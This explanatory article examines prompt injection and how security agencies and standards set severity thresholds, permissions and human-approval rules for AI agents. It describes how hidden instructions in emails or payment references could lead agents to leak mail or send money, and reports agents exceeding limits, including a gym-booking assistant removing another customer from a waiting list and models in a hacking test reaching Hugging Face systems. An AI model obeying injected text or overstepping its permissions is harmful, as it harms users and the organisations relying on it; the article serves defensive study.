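# When prompt injection is too dangerous: how guidance defines high-impact permissions and severity thresholds for language models

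## Prompt injection, permissions and why severity decides

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. It affects email assistants, coding tools, customer-service chatbots and any other software that passes outside text to a language model. No complete fix exists, so security agencies advise organisations to limit or avoid using language models where a successful attack would do too much harm. A severity threshold is the level of possible harm at which that advice begins to apply. Some standards and laws written for wider purposes set similar thresholds. A threshold is useful only if two competent people applying the same text to the same system would agree on whether the system exceeds it.

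### How the attack works

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's rules. In an indirect one, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else, and may never use the system at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results published with the model, describes a typical case. A user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send all recent internal communications to an outsider. If the attack works, the model complies as though the user had asked.

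Developers largely solved a comparable problem in older software, SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer fixes the command in advance and passes the field's contents separately, so the database never interprets them as a command.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts which token comes next. The developer's rules, the user's request and the email's hidden sentence are all part of that sequence. Developers can mark the email as outside material, train the model to give real instructions priority over text that only resembles them, or scan incoming text for known tricks. These measures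 make the model less likely to act on the hidden sentence, but none creates the boundary between instructions and data that a database has, so David C thinks the flaw may never be fully mitigated.

### The same email, two assistants

The possible effects of the hidden sentence depend on the assistant's permissions. Permissions are what a system is technically able to read, change, send or run, regardless of its instructions. An assistant told never to forward mail still has permission to forward it if it has a working connection to the outgoing mail server.

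Suppose a company builds two versions of its email assistant on the same model. The first receives one message at a time and displays a summary. If a prompt injection works, the summary is false. It may leave out a deadline or urge the reader to call a fraudulent phone number. This can do real damage, but only by misleading the reader, who may notice something odd. The assistant cannot leak the company's correspondence because it has no access to it.

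The second version is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It has one tool that searches the whole mailbox and another that sends messages. The same hidden sentence can now lead the agent to search the mailbox, collect information and send it, perhaps before the user has read any of the summary. The model and the attacker's text are the same in both versions.

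Removing either tool changes the harm. An agent that can send messages but not search them might email a fraudulent request to a colleague in the user's name, but it could not leak the archive. If it could search but not send, it could show private messages on the user's own screen, which would do the attacker little good. Anthropic describes injection as especially dangerous when a model can both reach private data and act for the user, and the example shows why, since stealing the messages requires both abilities. Even an assistant that appears only to answer questions can sometimes send data out. If the display automatically loads images from web addresses in the model's answer, an attacker can have private text written into such an address, and loading the image then transmits that text.

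In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, research lead at the security vendor Ox Security, says, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." The attacker only has to get the agent to use them.

The usual engineering response is least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. Under this rule, an assistant that summarises one message at a time would lose the ability to search the mailbox. The rule helps less when the task itself requires the dangerous permission. An agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments, so somebody still has to judge whether a wrong payment would be severe enough to keep a language model from doing the job.

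### Why likelihood cannot settle the matter

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. For most software flaws, organisations reduce the likelihood by installing patches that fix them. Defences against prompt injection only lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and a persistent attacker can keep trying.

Take a defence that stops 99 attempts in every 100. If attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

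1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%, and emails cost almost nothing to send. One percent is a reasonable starting point, since Anthropic measured 1.4% for attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working in a web browser with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment.

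Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark it built with the security-testing firm Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI institutes and other developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models, in 28 scenarios where the injection tries to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or an unintended payment. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, with safeguards on, against a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. These two results can't be used to rank the models, because the choice of attacks and settings changes the success rate considerably. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier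 OpenAI model, the rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

Anthropic's figures also show how far real attempts are from being independent. The table compares them with what the formula would predict from the single-attempt rate. The coding figures come from a separate test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and the single-attempt rate for that test is an average over all the scenarios.

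| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | about 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | about 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | about 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

The formula always overestimates because targets differ. Successes are concentrated among weak targets, while attacks on others fail however often the attacker tries. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed on one target in a hundred and never on the rest, the average success rate is 1%, and a hundred attempts on a random target still have only a 1% chance of even one success.

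Automated attack tools tend to find one trick that works and reuse it in new wording, according to research at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282. A small model retrained on the larger collection fell for unfamiliar attacks in as many as 19 of 40 test tasks, while the same model retrained on the smaller collection fell for them in 11. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked tasks already known to be weak. The result is still a good reason to ask, when a vendor claims to have survived thousands of attacks, how many of them were different.

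By contrast, an attacker who learns from failure becomes more likely to succeed. Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapted to them, and Anthropic warns that good results on a fixed list of known attacks can give false confidence. In the same university study, attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots, even on models trained with the researchers' own improved defence. The 63% figure therefore doesn't predict the risk for any particular system, but a small chance per attempt can still become a substantial one when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

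TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that test percentages are not breach probabilities. Anthropic's adaptive tests let the attacker practise on the exact scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with each failure. But Anthropic also notes that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page, so the owner of one agent cannot count or limit the number of attempts.

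The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful about the latest results. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. At ten attempts per scenario, that makes 1,290 failed attempts, which is strong evidence of a low success rate in that product but cannot establish a rate of zero. If one attempt in 430 succeeded on average and the attempts were independent, a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in twenty. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that calculation suggests. The result also depends on the product around the model, since attacks on the same model without those safeguards succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

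Residual risk is the risk that remains after all available defences are in place. Its likelihood is hard to estimate because it depends on attackers who have not tried yet, using methods nobody has tested. Its consequences are easier to assess, since an organisation can list what its agent can read, change, send and run, then judge how much harm each could do and how fully and quickly anyone could undo it. The decision to restrict the agent therefore rests largely on the possible consequences.

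Severity largely decides whether a permission is too dangerous to grant, but the likelihood of a successful attack also matters. An assistant that reads only documents written by a company's own staff will face fewer attackers than one that opens mail from strangers. The choice of model matters too. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. But if one successful attack would be intolerable, even 2.3% is hard to accept.

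### Three kinds of restriction

A restriction is any limit that an organisation sets because of severity. The most complete restriction is to not use the model and instead give the task to a person or to ordinary software that follows fixed rules, depending on the job. This eliminates prompt injection from the task, but also loses whatever the model would have contributed. For the email assistant, it might make sense in the legal department's mailbox, for example, but be excessive in another.

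Removing a permission prevents a particular outcome without changing the model. Without the sending tool, the email agent cannot mail the archive to anyone, however many times an attacker tries. The permission can also be restricted instead of removed entirely, so the agent might save drafts but not send them, or send only to addresses inside the company. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because a prompt instruction forbidding outside addresses is text in the same sequence as the attacker's, and the model may follow either.

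The remaining option is human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before the system carries it out. It preserves the most usefulness but is also the easiest to do badly. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to follow a written confirmation policy, under which the model must get the user's consent before actions such as making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing access rights. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data was about the same with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

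Those tests measured a model's own mistakes more than deliberate attacks, but the remaining failures matter for both. Under this kind of policy, the model has to recognise when to request approval, and an attacker who can redirect the model may be able to stop it from doing so. A payment system that refuses to release money until a person presses a button works even if the model never requests approval, but it still depends on the person. Somebody who confirms forty routine messages a day will probably confirm the forty-first, and if the prompt shows only the recipient's name, they cannot see that the attachment contains the archive. Approval works best for rare actions whose effects the approver can see before agreeing.

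## The UK test: whether a system can tolerate the remaining risk

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published a post on prompt injection on 8 December 2025. David C, then the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security professionals. His one-sentence severity threshold is that a system "may not be a good use case" for a large language model if the remaining risk is more than the system's security can tolerate.

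### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of data leaks pushed developers towards safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C doubts that a fix for prompt injection will arrive, so a security team can't count on deploying its systems now and installing one later. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without designing for the flaw.

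He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Suppose a bank's web server can open every customer's statements and displays whichever one the web address specifies. A customer who changes the number in the address can then read a stranger's statement. The bank can fix this by having the server check that the logged-in customer owns the account.

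That check doesn't help with a language model, which David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy". If text hidden by a stranger leads a bank's assistant to send money, the request comes from the customer's own session and concerns the customer's own account, so it passes the ownership check. Nothing in the request shows whether the customer or the hidden text prompted it.

### Three tools, tried on a bank assistant

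David C described the bank assistant in an older post, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, in August 2023. Account holders ask the assistant questions or give it instructions about their money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request and hides an injection in the payment reference, the short note that accompanies it. When the customer asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant reads the injection along with her transactions and sends her money to the attacker.

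David C's 2025 post offers three ways to judge or reduce the danger of such a system. One is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool connected to the model, and to treat the worst result as the impact of a successful injection. If the bank assistant can pay anyone, the attacker can take as much as the bank's payment limits allow, even if the customer only asked about her spending. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the agency has since repeated the point in a briefing on unapproved AI tools, warning that an attacker who exploits an agent can gain the same data, services and privileges as the agent.

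Two engineers with the same list of tools should identify much the same worst case, but they may disagree about its size because David C does not specify whether to count one victim or all of them. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, and its assistant can pay anyone up to £250 a day from each customer's account. One customer could lose £250 in a day, and all of them together could lose £25 million. An attacker who had their account details could send every customer a malicious payment reference for £1,000 in total, by paying each of them a penny.

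David C also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. He takes this rule from an exchange on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a company would not give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so it should not give that access to a model that is reading the outsider's email.

The only thing a stranger can do to the customer's account is pay money into it, so the assistant should be unable to make transfers once it has read the stranger's payment reference. It could still obey "pay the plumber £80" if it had read only the customer's message, but not "pay the plumber's latest invoice", because it would have to read an invoice the plumber wrote. The bank would also have to start a new session between tasks, because the reference would otherwise remain in the text the model works from.

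Taken literally, the rule is even stricter. An assistant with a stranger's privileges could not answer the original question, because a stranger cannot see the customer's balance. David C's email example is looser and rules out only "privileged tools", a term he does not define. The bank could avoid this problem by having ordinary software add up the month's spending and give the model only the totals.

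His remaining suggestion is to prefer deterministic safeguards, which follow fixed rules instead of relying on a model's judgement. They should limit what the system can do, because blocking malicious text in the input is unreliable. A filter that searches for "ignore previous instructions" also follows a fixed rule, but an attacker can evade it by rephrasing the sentence. A payment system that accepts only payees the customer has already approved will block payments to anyone else, however the attacker words the injection.

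The table applies the first two tools to four versions of the assistant. The last two versions include a deterministic safeguard.

| What the assistant can do | Attacker's worst case | Acceptable after reading a stranger's text? |
|---|---|---|
| Read transactions and answer on screen | Mislead the customer | Yes, on the looser reading |
| Pay anyone, up to £250 a day | Steal £250 a day from each customer | No |
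| Pay only approved payees, up to £250 a day | Send unwanted payments to people the customer already pays | No |
| Prepare a payment that the customer must confirm in the bank's app | Trick the customer into confirming | Yes, on the looser reading |

In the third version, the two tools give different results. The worst case is modest, at least if none of the approved payees is the attacker, and the customer can probably get the money back. But a stranger is not allowed to order any payment, so the system still breaks the privilege rule. David C calls the rule "attractively simple" and does not explain what to do when a system breaks it but little is at stake.

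David C's 2023 post came closer to naming a use that would be too dangerous. He compared language models to beta software, an unfinished product released for testing, and suggested that an organisation might not let such a product make transactions for customers. He was cautious partly because the technology was new. The 2025 post argues that models are confusable by nature, which would also apply to a mature product, but it makes no similar remark about payments.

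### Two owners, two answers

The 2025 threshold does not include a scale of harm or a list of intolerable outcomes. David C refers to "those owning the risk" but does not say how senior they should be or whether anyone should review their decision.

Imagine that two banks build the second version in the table. The risk owner at one bank plans to refund every victim, expects the losses to be small compared with the card fraud the bank already absorbs, and launches. The risk owner at the other worries about customers who would miss their rent while waiting for a refund, and refuses. Both owners have identified the same worst case and followed David C's post. A reviewer relying only on the post could not say that either was wrong.

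There are good reasons to leave the decision with the owner. A £250 loss that is trivial for a company can be serious for a pensioner. The bank knows things the agency doesn't, such as how quickly it can recall a payment and how much fraud it already suffers. A central list would also block harmless actions. For example, a ban on payments would stop an assistant from moving money between a customer's own accounts.

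Organisations already make similar decisions about people. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, compares agents to insider threats because both can be manipulated. A bank that limits how much a clerk may pay out without a second signature could use that limit as a starting point for an AI assistant. It should probably set the assistant's limit lower, because one sentence that fools the assistant may fool it in thousands of accounts on the same day.

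But the owner of a risk is often not the person who would suffer the harm. If an attack succeeds, the customer loses the money and has to ask for it back, even though it is the bank that gains from launching the assistant. The threshold sentence refers to what the system's *security* can tolerate, which leaves open whether the customer's losses count. The owner also has to estimate how likely an attack is, so two owners with the same tolerance can reach different verdicts. Even an owner who finds the risk intolerable has some room to proceed, because David C writes only that the system "may not be" a good use.

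Letting the owner decide is easiest to defend when the organisation would bear the loss itself. When outsiders would bear it, the rule needs a firmer standard than the owner's judgement. David C does not ask owners to write down a limit before they assess the system, but they could. For example, an owner could require that the losses customers suffer before staff can halt the system total less than £1 million. A second person could then compare the worst case with that limit.

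### What the ETSI baseline requires

David C aligns his practical advice with TS 104 223, an April 2025 technical specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). That specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is now a full European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI adopted the standard on the day his post appeared and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The standard builds partly on the UK's code of practice on AI security, and WiredGov reports a plan to bring the code into line with it.

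Anyone who follows the standard must assess the security risks and possible defences when deciding whether to create an AI system, and must document the business need. A separate provision requires developers and operators to grant the system only the permissions its functions need, and to assess the risks of those permissions.

Under the provision on permissions, the bank assistant should not be able to make payments if its function is to answer questions about spending. But the bank decides what the function is. If it describes the product as an assistant that also makes payments, the function requires the permission, and the risk assessment is the only remaining ground for refusing it.

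For that assessment, ETSI sets no level of severity at which an operator must withhold a permission or abandon the system. It requires operators to choose controls based on several considerations, including cost, and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". It also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after controls are applied. An auditor could establish that the bank made an assessment and that the permissions match the product's functions, but not that the bank tolerated too much risk.

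ETSI does more than David C for the people who may bear the loss. It requires developers to tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. The notice should describe the potential impact and recommend what to do. Prompt injection seems to be a threat that developers cannot resolve, so the bank would have to warn its customers. A customer who dislikes the risk could then avoid the assistant but could not change what it can do.

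### What the agency added in 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May the agency endorsed agents for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk work. The endorsement came in the agency's post summarising joint guidance it had co-signed with agencies from four other countries. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, the agency returned to the question of whether a system can tolerate the remaining risk. The August advice is interim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will replace it.

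The August advice is that organisations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they accept before they choose controls. They should add safeguards where the consequences of failure would exceed their tolerance, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. In December, intolerable risk was a reason to doubt whether a language model belonged in the system. The two positions are compatible if the August advice applies first and the December advice applies to the risk that remains after safeguards are added. But an owner who read only the August advice could respond to a dangerous permission by adding safeguards, without considering whether to remove the permission.

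The choice of extra safeguards is also wider. Graham Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists classifiers, which try to recognise dangerous text or behaviour, alongside deterministic provers and other technical controls. A classifier is often a model itself, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. The NCSC adds that organisations should not rely on prompts alone.

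It also supplies scales, though they measure the strength of the defences. The network access scale has four levels, from unrestricted access to no external connection and a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing goes from sharing a machine with other work to using dedicated hardware. Turner reports that the agency considers an isolated, disconnected environment the most robust choice for particularly high-risk activities. Isolation suits an agent that analyses suspicious files, but it is little use to the bank assistant, which needs a connection to the payment system to do its job and can misuse that connection.

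The August advice partly addresses who decides. For higher-risk uses, the agency recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity. It also asks organisations to identify "red lines" that the agent must not cross, but each organisation sets its own, so the two banks could still choose different ones.

The agency came closest to ranking actions by risk in September, for the narrower field of cyber defence. *One does not simply defend agentically*, by NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, sets out a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* explains that the safest actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system directly. Chismon also wants more research on how to prove that "low risk" actions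 really are low risk. One open question is whether AI can use an organisation's traffic logs to show conclusively that every route its clients use to connect is known. Without that proof, an agent that closes an apparently unused route could cut off a client who depends on it.

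## The Five Eyes rule: agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the NCSC co-signed, sets a stricter limit than the NCSC's own test. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published it on 1 May 2026 with the NCSC, the NCSC's Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, and America's National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The six agencies come from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

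The six agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They add that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

Under David C's test, a bank could let an agent make payments if the risk owner could tolerate the losses. Under the joint rule, an agent should not make payments if that is not a low-risk task, even if the bank could tolerate the losses. For repetitive tasks, even low-risk ones, the agencies suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process altogether, because these may carry less risk.

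### Severity without a scale

The agencies define neither "low-risk" nor "non-sensitive". They recommend fitting agents' risks to the organisation's existing security model and attitude to risk, which leaves much of the decision to the owner.

Their examples of excessive access offer some help. These include a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings instead of only its user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The examples imply that narrower versions would be acceptable. But one person's calendar can reveal a planned takeover, and most work inboxes contain something confidential. A reviewer who thinks "non-sensitive" excludes all confidential text would reject almost every email assistant, while one guided by the examples would accept an assistant confined to its user's mailbox.

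The agencies tell organisations to assess each action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility (how fully and quickly someone can undo the effect), then apply appropriate safeguards. They give no scale for any of the three and no method of combining them. Two reviewers could therefore agree that misuse of an agent's power to email customer records would be severe, unlikely and impossible to undo, yet disagree about whether the action is acceptable. One might accept it because the model did well in injection tests, which makes misuse unlikely. The other might reject it, giving likelihood little weight because attackers can keep trying. Risk matrices, the grids that organisations often use to combine such ratings, have known weaknesses of their own.

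Reversibility also varies between organisations. Deleting a customer database could put a company out of business if it has no tested backups, but would otherwise disrupt its work for a few hours.

The agencies name some actions that need a human check because mistakes could do serious harm: system resets, network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. They also want a person to review and approve any request to delete logs or audit records before it goes ahead. They illustrate the risk with a malicious insider who asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

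Log deletion is the easiest example to apply because reviewers will probably agree on whether a file is a log. Network egress is much harder. Every web search sends a query out of the network, so under a literal reading, a price-comparison agent would need approval for each page it opens. Counting only transfers of company data would let the agent search without approval, but a web address can carry private text, as in the image-loading trick.

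There is some evidence that people can agree on what kinds of harm a tool could do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people independently labelled 120 software tools, a set chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They used a shared codebook to record what each tool could do, such as spend, send or delete, whether it handled sensitive data, and whether it affected anyone besides the user. Agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for the other two labels, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, the labellers did not rate how bad the consequences would be, so two reviewers with a similar codebook would probably pick out the same deletion tools but might still disagree about which records are "critical".

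Scored examples could narrow that disagreement, but the six agencies provide none. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 on which a model graded harm in coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

The agencies say several agents should approve a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action should need a person's approval as well. They don't define either level, and the moderate level relies on models that may share a weakness. Suppose three agents must all approve an action and each misses one attack in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss one attack in a thousand. If they use the same model and read the same malicious text, one trick may fool them all, leaving the miss rate near one in ten. The agencies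 also warn that a compromised agent can exploit the mechanisms agents use to reach consensus.

Under the Five Eyes guidance, the system's designers or operators decide when a person must approve an action, never the agent. A confirmation policy like OpenAI's, which relies on the model to identify when it needs confirmation, would therefore not be enough on its own.

### A low-risk tool with high privileges

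In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and supplier correspondence. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust the agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

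The agencies do not identify the tool, but it could be one that tracks deliveries. On its own, the worst such a tool could do is report a false delivery date. But the agent reads whatever the tracker returns, including any instructions an attacker has added. A reviewer who rated the tracker, the mailbox and the payment system separately would call the tracker low-risk and probably spend little time on it. The tracker's rating should instead reflect the most harmful permission of any agent that reads its output.

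Even that may be too low, because other agents trust the procurement agent. If one of them updates the company's accounts, the attacker may be able to falsify those too. Two reviewers who agree about every component could still disagree about the system if one stops at the procurement agent and the other follows its outputs into accounting.

Enforced barriers would limit how far an attacker can get. The agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries between them, and checking authorisation again for every request. In their customer-support scenario, the organisation does neither. The support agent relies on authorisation decisions saved at start-up, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use account-management functions, then move to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

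The agencies blame the procurement incident on excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls. They do not say that the organisation should have kept agents out of procurement, although approving payments does not seem like a low-risk task.

### Whether high-impact actions are allowed

The agencies tell organisations to require human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, meaning a single step whose harm would be large or hard to reverse. OWASP, a security non-profit, also requires this. The agencies also want agents to use credentials issued only when needed for these actions. It is not obvious why an organisation that followed the low-risk rule would need either safeguard, since agents that do only low-risk tasks should seldom attempt a high-impact action.

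One explanation is that a low-risk task can include or lead to a high-impact action. The agencies want controls to ensure that agents approved for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". Requiring approval for such actions would then keep agents within their permitted tasks without expanding what those tasks include.

An Australian incident in August fits this explanation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report of it in a notice on 11 August. According to the report, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo. The directorate presents this as an agent finding an unintended shortcut, not as a prompt injection. Most people would have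 called booking a gym class low-risk, and few would have listed removing other customers from a waiting list among the agent's permissions. Requiring approval would have helped only if the system stopped unfamiliar actions by default, since nobody could have written a rule for an action they had not foreseen.

Another explanation is that the limit is temporary. The agencies conclude that organisations should begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent gains independence in steps under continued human oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) supported this interpretation in a notice on 24 July, after OpenAI models taking a hacking test gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. The notice advised starting with "lower-risk" uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. It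 also recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", although an organisation that limited its agents to non-sensitive tasks should have few sensitive actions to approve. The August notice returned to the stricter wording, telling individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

If the limit is temporary, organisations need to know when they may move beyond it. The agencies tell them to use continuous evaluation to decide whether to expand or reduce an agent's scope, but don't say what results would justify expanding it. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An organisation could therefore cite the guidance to justify either waiting indefinitely or expanding after a few good months.

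A more permissive interpretation is that human approval makes a task low-risk. The agencies do not specify whether to rate a task before or after adding safeguards. A reviewer who rates invoice payment before safeguards would not let an agent do it, at least for now, while one who rates it afterwards could allow it as long as a person confirms each payment. Almost any task could qualify this way, so the ban's effectiveness would depend on how carefully people check what they approve.

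### How well people review requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's August 2026 figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier put the rate at 93%. These figures alone do not show that users are careless, because most of the requested commands are probably safe. It matters more whether users notice a dangerous one.

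Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with automated checks by default, so it had an interest in showing that human review is weak. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, and an engineer looking after a live database might be more careful. Still, the decline over the session is a bad sign for anyone who reviews commands all day.

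Yan found better but still limited results among people who do not work in software. In one group, 34 participants supervised a scripted assistant through a short simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. Thirty participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a real user might have welcomed. More worryingly, 12 let it read private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

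The requests in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. This may explain the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%, but so may the smaller number of requests or the different tasks. Neither study used real attacks on participants' own systems, and an attacker would have reason to choose an action that looks like part of the job.

Software practitioners' accounts of their own habits support the same conclusion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee objected that, without broader permissions, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Although people probably overstate their diligence in such surveys,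 a third admitted that they had become less careful over time.

Many of the respondents, who were experienced users, nevertheless set absolute limits. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Only 23% would never allow deletion, although 69% were less willing to allow it than other actions. Respondents disagreed about whether the same permission should be banned or considered carefully.

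Some users stop reviewing an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using data from late 2025 and early 2026, reports that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions of experience, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many have moved from approving each step to watching the work. Users who watch can stop a long job that is going wrong, but they cannot recall a file the agent has already sent.

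*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in that file.

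### Making approval more useful

Developers can ask people to review fewer actions so that each one gets more attention. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions sampled from its public API appeared irreversible, so a person who reviewed only those would see about one action in 125. The estimate relies on Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic could see little of the systems in which customers ran their agents. Reviewing only irreversible actions could also miss harmful ones, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's booking system for a day before staff restored it.

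*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* describes several approaches to approval. Some products ask for it only when an agent tries to leave a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what its actions can affect. Cursor, a coding tool, lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn the user, require a further check or deny it. Unlike the agencies' two levels of stakes, these settings include an outright ban. Other systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step.

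Users seem to examine plans more critically than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests. They probably reject some of those plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they are concerned about safety. Users also approve a plan before the agent reads most of the material in which an attacker could hide instructions, so their approval offers protection only if software holds the agent to the plan.

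Approval requests could contain better information. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible, and distinguishing what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, a request to pay an invoice might show that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday and that the bank cannot recall the payment.

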